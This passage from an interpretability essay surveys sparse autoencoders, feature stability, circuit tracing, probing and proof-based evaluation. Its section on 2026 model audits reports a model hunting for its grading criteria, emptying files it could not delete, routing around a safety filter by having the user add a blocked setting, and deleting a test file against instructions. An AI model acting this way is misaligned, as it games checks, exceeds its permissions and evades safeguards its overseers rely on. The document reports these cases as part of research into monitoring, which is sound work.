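Better reconstruction tends to come with less stability here, but the variant also matters. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80, but had about a third as many unstable latents.

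Training on more data makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2 percent of the latents strictly matched. With 50 million, 29 percent did. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

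Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had fewer unstable latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the autoencoder's weights for the same purpose. Such methods make results easier to reproduce, but a dictionary selected for recurring latents will be more stable whether or not the network uses those latents.

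### Autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They tested automated descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, much as Bricken and colleagues had. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the descriptions then did little better than guessing.

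A random network has learned nothing, but it may still pass on structure already in the text. Latents in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers, while latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A good description of a latent therefore shows that it has a pattern, but the pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

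Stability is a better test in this respect. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the feature descriptions could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, each writing direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned, so the result is less damaging than it would be if the directions were fully random.

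Their other experiment used artificial activations with known features: 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. Nearly all of those were among the most common. The space was crowded, with 100 dimensions where the k² log m of Garg and colleagues gives about 3,200, up to a constant factor. Features may be easier to recover from a real layer, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with mostly wrong directions.

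### When theory guarantees a unique answer

Identifiability theory studies when data allow only one description. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines such results into three steps. First, networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to linear mixing. For example, a layer that stored h1 + h3 and h1 − h3 would contain h1 and h3 in mixed form. Second, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives guarantees for separating the mixed features. Third, tests with people show whether the results match human concepts.

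The second step relies on sparsity, and in the four-pixel network sparsity leads to the six cases instead of the three parts. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues makes a similar assumption more openly. It gives four conditions under which runs on more and less data end up with the same latents:

- Both runs have the same training objective.
- Both have enough data to represent that objective accurately.
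- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- All the best solutions contain the same directions, apart from their order.

The last condition assumes the uniqueness that is in dispute.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive uniqueness from more basic assumptions. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, that at most K of M features are active at once, and that the feature directions differ enough for the strengths to be recoverable. They also assume that the inputs vary enough that, for every choice of K features, no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains all the combinations of strengths. Under these assumptions, every other exact dictionary needs at least K active features for some input, and any smaller one needs at least 2K.

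The four-pixel images aren't rich, because each hidden unit is only ever 0 or 1. If pixels could be grey, with brightnesses of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the hidden activations would be (0.8, 0.5, 0.3). None of the six patterns matches this, and no finite list of whole cases could cover every such combination. The three parts still reconstruct it exactly. (The theorem itself concerns layers with more features than dimensions.)

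Peng and colleagues also proved that, under further assumptions, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common true features, provided it has the right number of active latents. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, would then differ because each finds a different part of one true set. This leads to three predictions, which they tested with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers:

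- *Features should persist as dictionaries grow.* Of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 percent for one model and 69 percent for the other had a match in every larger dictionary.
- *Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap.* Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched. For principal components, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0 and never above 15 percent.
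- *General features lost through splitting should return.* With 512 latents, one latent for the initial letter "a" responded to 96 percent of the examples starting with "ab". With 2,048 it responded to 24 percent, and with 131,072 to 95 percent.

The dip in the last test disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more active latents. This suggests another explanation for the compounds that Leask and colleagues found. Their dictionaries for GPT-2 grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, so the larger dictionaries may have had to pack several features into one latent.

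The two embedding models also shared features, such as "mechanical bearings" and "trade tariffs". About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest dictionaries had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a latent in the other. These matches are some evidence that some features don't depend on one network, but more than 90 percent of the latents had no match at that threshold.

These are the best results the realists have, but about 30 percent of the directions did not persist, and nobody has yet repeated the tests on the residual stream of a language model. Also, when one feature always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies "short", the theory determines which inputs activate each feature but not the exact directions.

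### What the results mean for word meaning

Philosophers have a related dispute about language. According to meaning holism, words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they represent words in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival account, in which the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

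*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) defends holism against this account. Absorption and compound latents show that sparsity doesn't reliably lead to basic units of meaning. Many latents respond to punctuation or computer code and have little to do with meaning. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest of four latents stands for forms of "grow", which explains very little. Grindrod therefore places features alongside words as further points in the same network of similarities.

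This requires the features to be countable. A third direction lies between any two, and a network of separate points can't include infinitely many directions. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That seems right for this pair, but Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday, which may lie between two days on a circle, suggests that some features are continuous. The results of Peng and colleagues also weaken the argument from absorption, because absorption may partly result from too few active latents. They don't affect the objection that many latents aren't about meaning.

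### What would settle it

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across seeds, training runs and model sizes. What stays the same might be a subspace or an algorithm rather than a list of features.

Finding the same features in repeated runs isn't enough to settle the disagreement between realists and pragmatists. On the black-and-white images, every successful run with six latents and an L1 penalty would find the same six patterns. A realist would still call that result wrong, because the network computes with three units.

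New inputs would be more informative. On the grey image with activations (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), the best single pattern misses 13 percent of the squared length, while the three parts miss none of it. Damaging the network would also help. If h1 were stuck at 0, one latent would stop activating in the description by parts. Three would stop activating together in the description by cases, which gives no reason to expect this.

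For a language model, the corresponding experiment would take rival dictionaries that do equally well on ordinary text and test how well each predicts the model's behaviour on unfamiliar text and after damage to its weights. The realists would have a strong case if the same dictionary predicted best across many behaviours, and the pragmatists would if the best dictionary changed with the behaviour or the rivals predicted equally well. Peng and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing dictionaries trained on different texts, but they tested whether directions recur, not whether they predict what the model will do.

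## Which definitions work inside large language models

A definition of a feature can work in a large language model in three senses: researchers can find the features in a model of that size, the features account for most of what the model does, or they help with a practical task more than a simpler tool would. A definition can work in one sense and fail in the others. Neurons, for example, need no search, but a single prediction can involve hundreds of thousands of them.

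### Finding directions in a large model

In 2023, sparse autoencoders worked on a one-layer model, but nobody knew whether they would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

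| Latents in the dictionary | Never active in 10 million tokens | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dictionary 32 times as large had only about 11 times as many active latents. Some of the inactive latents may respond to rare concepts, since a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually be missing from a sample of 10 million.

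Many latents each responded to a single concept in several languages. One for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception or errors in code. When Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its highest normal value, the model added crossing a bridge to its advice to walk to a nearby grocery store. They warn against reading too much into the deception latents, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

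A latent's name can also fail to describe most of the text that activates it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. The name fits only the strongest activations. As with the Arabic script latent in the one-layer model, keeping only activations above a high threshold gives a precise set of inputs but discards most of the cases in which the latent is active.

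Size has not been the main obstacle since then. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* (2026) describes how to collect activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Collecting them for 3 billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire reached 10,000 tokens per second by adapting software built for serving such models to users, which reduces the time to three and a half days.

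Researchers outside the companies mostly work with smaller public dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them, lists one for Llama 3.3 70B. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of what determines the language a model answers in, uses dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

### Tracing the steps behind an answer

To see how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need the links between latents as well as a list of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced these links in *Circuit Tracing* by training cross-layer transcoders to stand in for the MLP blocks of two models.

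| Model | Latents | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model with 18 layers | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The dictionary for Haiku is three times as large as the smaller model's and still misses nearly twice as much. The cross-layer transcoders matched the smaller model's next token for only about half of the prompts. That test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model had predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

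To explain one particular answer, they build a corrected copy of the model for that prompt:

1. They take the attention patterns and scaling factors from the original model and hold them fixed.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, they add the difference as an "error node". The copy now produces exactly the original's output.
3. They calculate what each active latent adds to each later one. With everything else fixed, this is the latent's activation times a weight, so the contributions simply add up.
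4. They remove the latents and links that hardly affect the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

The result is an attribution graph. In the four-pixel network, the graph for 1110 would show h1 and h2 each adding 1 to a total of 2. If the dictionary had no latent for h2, the second 1 would come from an error node, and the graph would not show what it stood for. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the answer ran through latents rather than error nodes. Their stricter score counts only complete paths from prompt to answer. It was 0.61 for one example graph and 0.37 for a graph of the same prompt built from ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer.

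The copy is built to match the original's output, so the match doesn't show that both work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries increased the errors in the size of the effects. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the copy takes its attention patterns from the original.

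In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they estimate that even there they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. One success was the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups of latents before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

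Latents also helped explain how Haiku writes rhymes. At the line break before the second line of a couplet, latents for possible last words such as "rabbit" were already active. Changing these latents at the line break changed how the line ended, but the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they looked at. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may lack latents for the planned words.

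A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps that the model takes. Suppose the four-pixel network had a second hidden layer that converted the number of lit pairs to 1 if any pair was lit and 0 otherwise. A faithful description of 1100 would then need two active latents, one per layer. But a single latent for the pattern (1, 0, 0) could write the output of both layers. With one such latent for each of the six patterns, the reconstruction is perfect and the sparsity penalty is lower, but the graph omits the second step.

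*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this effect from a one-week research project, along with preliminary evidence from real language models. In these models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a similar case. With single-layer transcoders, one path in the graph passed through seven latents for Copenhagen in a row, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into the first layer. The collapsed graph is much easier to read, but it hides how latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer.

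### Model audits in 2026

Dictionaries have nonetheless become part of the checks that Anthropic makes on new models. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tried out sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic monitored training with latents on a larger scale than before:

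1. An automated pipeline picked out latents for a list of concepts, such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) and distress, by comparing texts that differed in the concept.
2. Staff regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
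4. People read the most worrying of the rest.

In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so. An ordinary log would have contained both actions, but someone would have had to find them among many harmless ones.

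The latents are less informative about the model's reasons. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Latents for secrecy and policy violations were active. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions suggested that the original model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked that the model was evading a check, but not whether it thought doing so was wrong.

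Switching off the latents for bad behaviour is not a reliable way to prevent it. In experiments with an earlier version of the model, latents related to rule-breaking made destructive actions more likely in some contexts. In other contexts, they made these actions less likely, apparently because they drew attention to the risk and made the model more careful.

In another case, the dictionary seems to have lacked a relevant feature. The model was told not to modify any test files, but it deleted one that its changes had broken. The verbalizer's output described the model as thinking about a possible grader over roughly 10 percent of the tokens, though the model never mentioned one. The autoencoder had active latents for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. A verbalizer's output can include false details, so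 this isn't certain, but a theme that recurs over so many tokens is unlikely to be a chance error.

### Tests against simpler tools

These cases show that a dictionary can be useful, but not that it is better than the alternatives. The usual alternative is a probe, a classifier trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples of a concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that use latents. It focused on difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled training data, where latents that already represent concepts should give an advantage.

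Probes on latents won on some datasets, but a toolkit that included them did not consistently beat one made up of ordinary methods. Latents also looked promising initially for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods later did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, since newer autoencoders reconstruct activations better without a matching gain in such tasks.

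In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found that ordinary probes did better than probes on sparse autoencoder latents at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team then gave up most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes this as the turning point in opinion about them. The team kept them as tools, however, and later released Gemma Scope 2, one of the public collections that other researchers now use.

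Neel Nanda of that team defended the change of direction in a December 2025 talk. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers should test their methods on measurable tasks connected to safety instead of seeking a complete account of a model. Nanda's example is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, where simply adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complicated methods. Anthropic similarly suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested with vectors made by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for another, without a dictionary.

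Researchers have made similar comparisons for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour through its activations. In *AxBench*, a benchmark from Stanford University, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, and asking for the desired concept in the prompt worked best. The comparison with prompting is a little unfair to methods that work on activations, since one reason for wanting them is that a model might not follow its instructions. But sparse autoencoders also did worse than other methods that work on activations.

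In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They judged a latent by whether it was active whenever its concept appeared in the input, and whether changing it changed the concept's role in the output. They reproduced the basic results, extracting recognisable latents and steering with them, but success depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Latents on related themes were also hard to tell apart.

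Ronge and colleagues could not examine Claude 3 Sonnet, whose largest dictionary was far bigger than the public ones, so their results don't show that Anthropic's latents are equally fragile. But the results describe what an outside auditor would face today, and the researchers conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

### Finding concepts that nobody listed

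Defenders of dictionaries have two main replies, the first of which concerns how researchers score dictionaries. Heap and colleagues found that automated descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. agarriga thinks this mostly shows that automated descriptions are still bad, and that they will improve as language models learn to write more specific ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't address the probing results, which don't depend on descriptions.

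The other reply is that the tests measured the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have the concept in mind. All the comparisons above started from a known concept, which suits a probe. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionaries are for discovering unknown concepts rather than detecting known ones. A company can't collect examples of a kind of misbehaviour nobody has imagined, but it can look through the latents active in suspicious transcripts.

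The audit of Mythos Preview gives this argument some support. Anthropic began monitoring with a fixed list of concepts, and staff then added latents they had noticed while reading individual transcripts. Simple tools also had failures, since Anthropic's probe for awareness of being tested was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. But a dictionary can reveal only what it has a latent for, as the case of the deleted test file shows, where the discovery came from a different method.

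I find the argument for discovery a convincing reason to keep using dictionaries, but it needs its own test. One could give two groups of auditors the same model with hidden faults, let only one group use a dictionary, and count the faults each group finds in the same time. Once an auditor has identified a concept from a latent, they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

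### Proofs of a model's accuracy

None of these results is a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) introduced the compact proof, the most direct attempt to derive a guarantee from an understanding of a network's inner workings. A program called the verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long calculation, but never to a false bound.

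Extended to a row of 40 pixels, the four-pixel network would have 39 hidden units. Without an explanation, the verifier has to run the network on all 2^40 images, about 1.1 trillion. Given the explanation that each unit detects one lit pair, the verifier only has to check each unit on the four combinations of its two pixels, for a total of 156 checks. These checks complete the proof because no unit's output is ever negative, so the sum of the outputs is positive exactly when some pair is lit.

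Trained networks are less exact. Suppose each of the 39 units can be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction, and the network outputs class 1 when the sum exceeds 0.5. If the errors were random and independent, they would typically add up to about 0.07, too little to cause a mistake. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they add up to 0.78, so it can't rule out a mistake. Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless" and identify their build-up as a key obstacle. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

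Their own networks were transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP blocks, trained to output the largest of several numbers. The proofs became shorter when they used more of what they knew about the mechanism, and they used the tightness of the bound to measure how faithful an explanation was. Nearly all their attempts to shorten one part of the proof, about what information the attention heads copy, failed. They also learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

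*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a general way to judge mechanistic explanations because it rewards accuracy and simplicity. It would also be a neutral test between definitions of a feature, since the verifier accepts explanations in terms of neurons, directions or anything else. Wu and colleagues later extended the method to small networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups.

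No proof of this kind exists for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its transcoder misses 21.7 percent of what the MLP blocks produce, and a proof would have to assume the worst case for the missing part in every layer. Verifiers that work on pixels are similarly limited, and give guarantees for larger networks only when the pixels can change very little.

### The Merlin-Arthur game with a language model

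A guarantee is easier to get if the features are parts of the input. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the Merlin-Arthur game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and a language model answers from them. These models often answer even when the documents don't contain the answer.

The language model plays Arthur and gets a question and a passage. Merlin hides part of the passage to make the correct answer as likely as possible, and Morgana hides part of it to cause a wrong answer.

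Arthur trains on both versions and on the full passage. After Morgana's edit, training rewards both the correct answer and a refusal, so Arthur learns to refuse without anyone labelling questions as unanswerable. Completeness and soundness mean the same as in the original game.

Trying every way to mask a passage would take far too long, so both provers use AtMan, which hides one token at a time from the model's attention and measures how the probability of the answer changes.

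To turn the two scores into a measure of information, Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and everything else as the other. They then use the precision bound of Wäldchen and colleagues with κ, α and B set to 1:

Q ≥ 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s).

If completeness and soundness are both 90 percent, Q is at least 0.80. With equally common classes, the visible text then provides at least 1 − H(0.80) = 0.28 bits about the class. A low figure could simply mean that the model is bad at the task, so they divide by the information in the model's own answers:

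Explained Information Fraction = (1 − H(Q)) / (1 − H(C)),

where C is the model's accuracy on full passages. For C = 0.90 the denominator is 0.53 bits, and the fraction is 0.52. A second version counts only the questions that the model answers correctly in the first place, which makes the denominator 1.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on three collections of questions. The second version of the measure was at least 0.3 in every case, which corresponds to a precision of about 0.81. When given Morgana's passages, the trained models answered wrongly 25 to 60 percentage points less often than the original models, and 2 to 50 points less often than models with ordinary fine-tuning. On full passages, they were about as accurate as models with ordinary fine-tuning. The masked passages also helped train the program that looks up documents, which then ranked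 the right one first 2 to 11 percentage points more often.

The fall in wrong answers is valuable even if one doubts the bound, which rests on several assumptions. Setting κ to 1 ignores datasets like the one with fish and fruit, where scores are good even though the features are useless. Morgana may also be weaker than the theorem requires. If two sentences both contain the answer, hiding a token in either changes little, just as hiding a single pixel of 1111 leaves a lit pair. A method that hides one token at a time could therefore miss the combination that would fool Arthur. Morgana can also only hide text, so soundness doesn't cover forged documents.

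Unlike in the original game, Arthur also sees the question. A model that had memorised all the answers could ignore the passage and still get perfect completeness and soundness, because a correct answer counts as sound. For the measure to be good evidence that a model uses the passage, the questions must therefore be ones it can't answer from memory.

Even then, the guarantee applies to the evidence, not to the model's internal features. The features here are the words that Merlin leaves visible, and both scores depend only on Arthur's answers. In the four-pixel game, an Arthur with a hidden unit for each lit pair would get the same scores as an Arthur that looked up every answer in a table.
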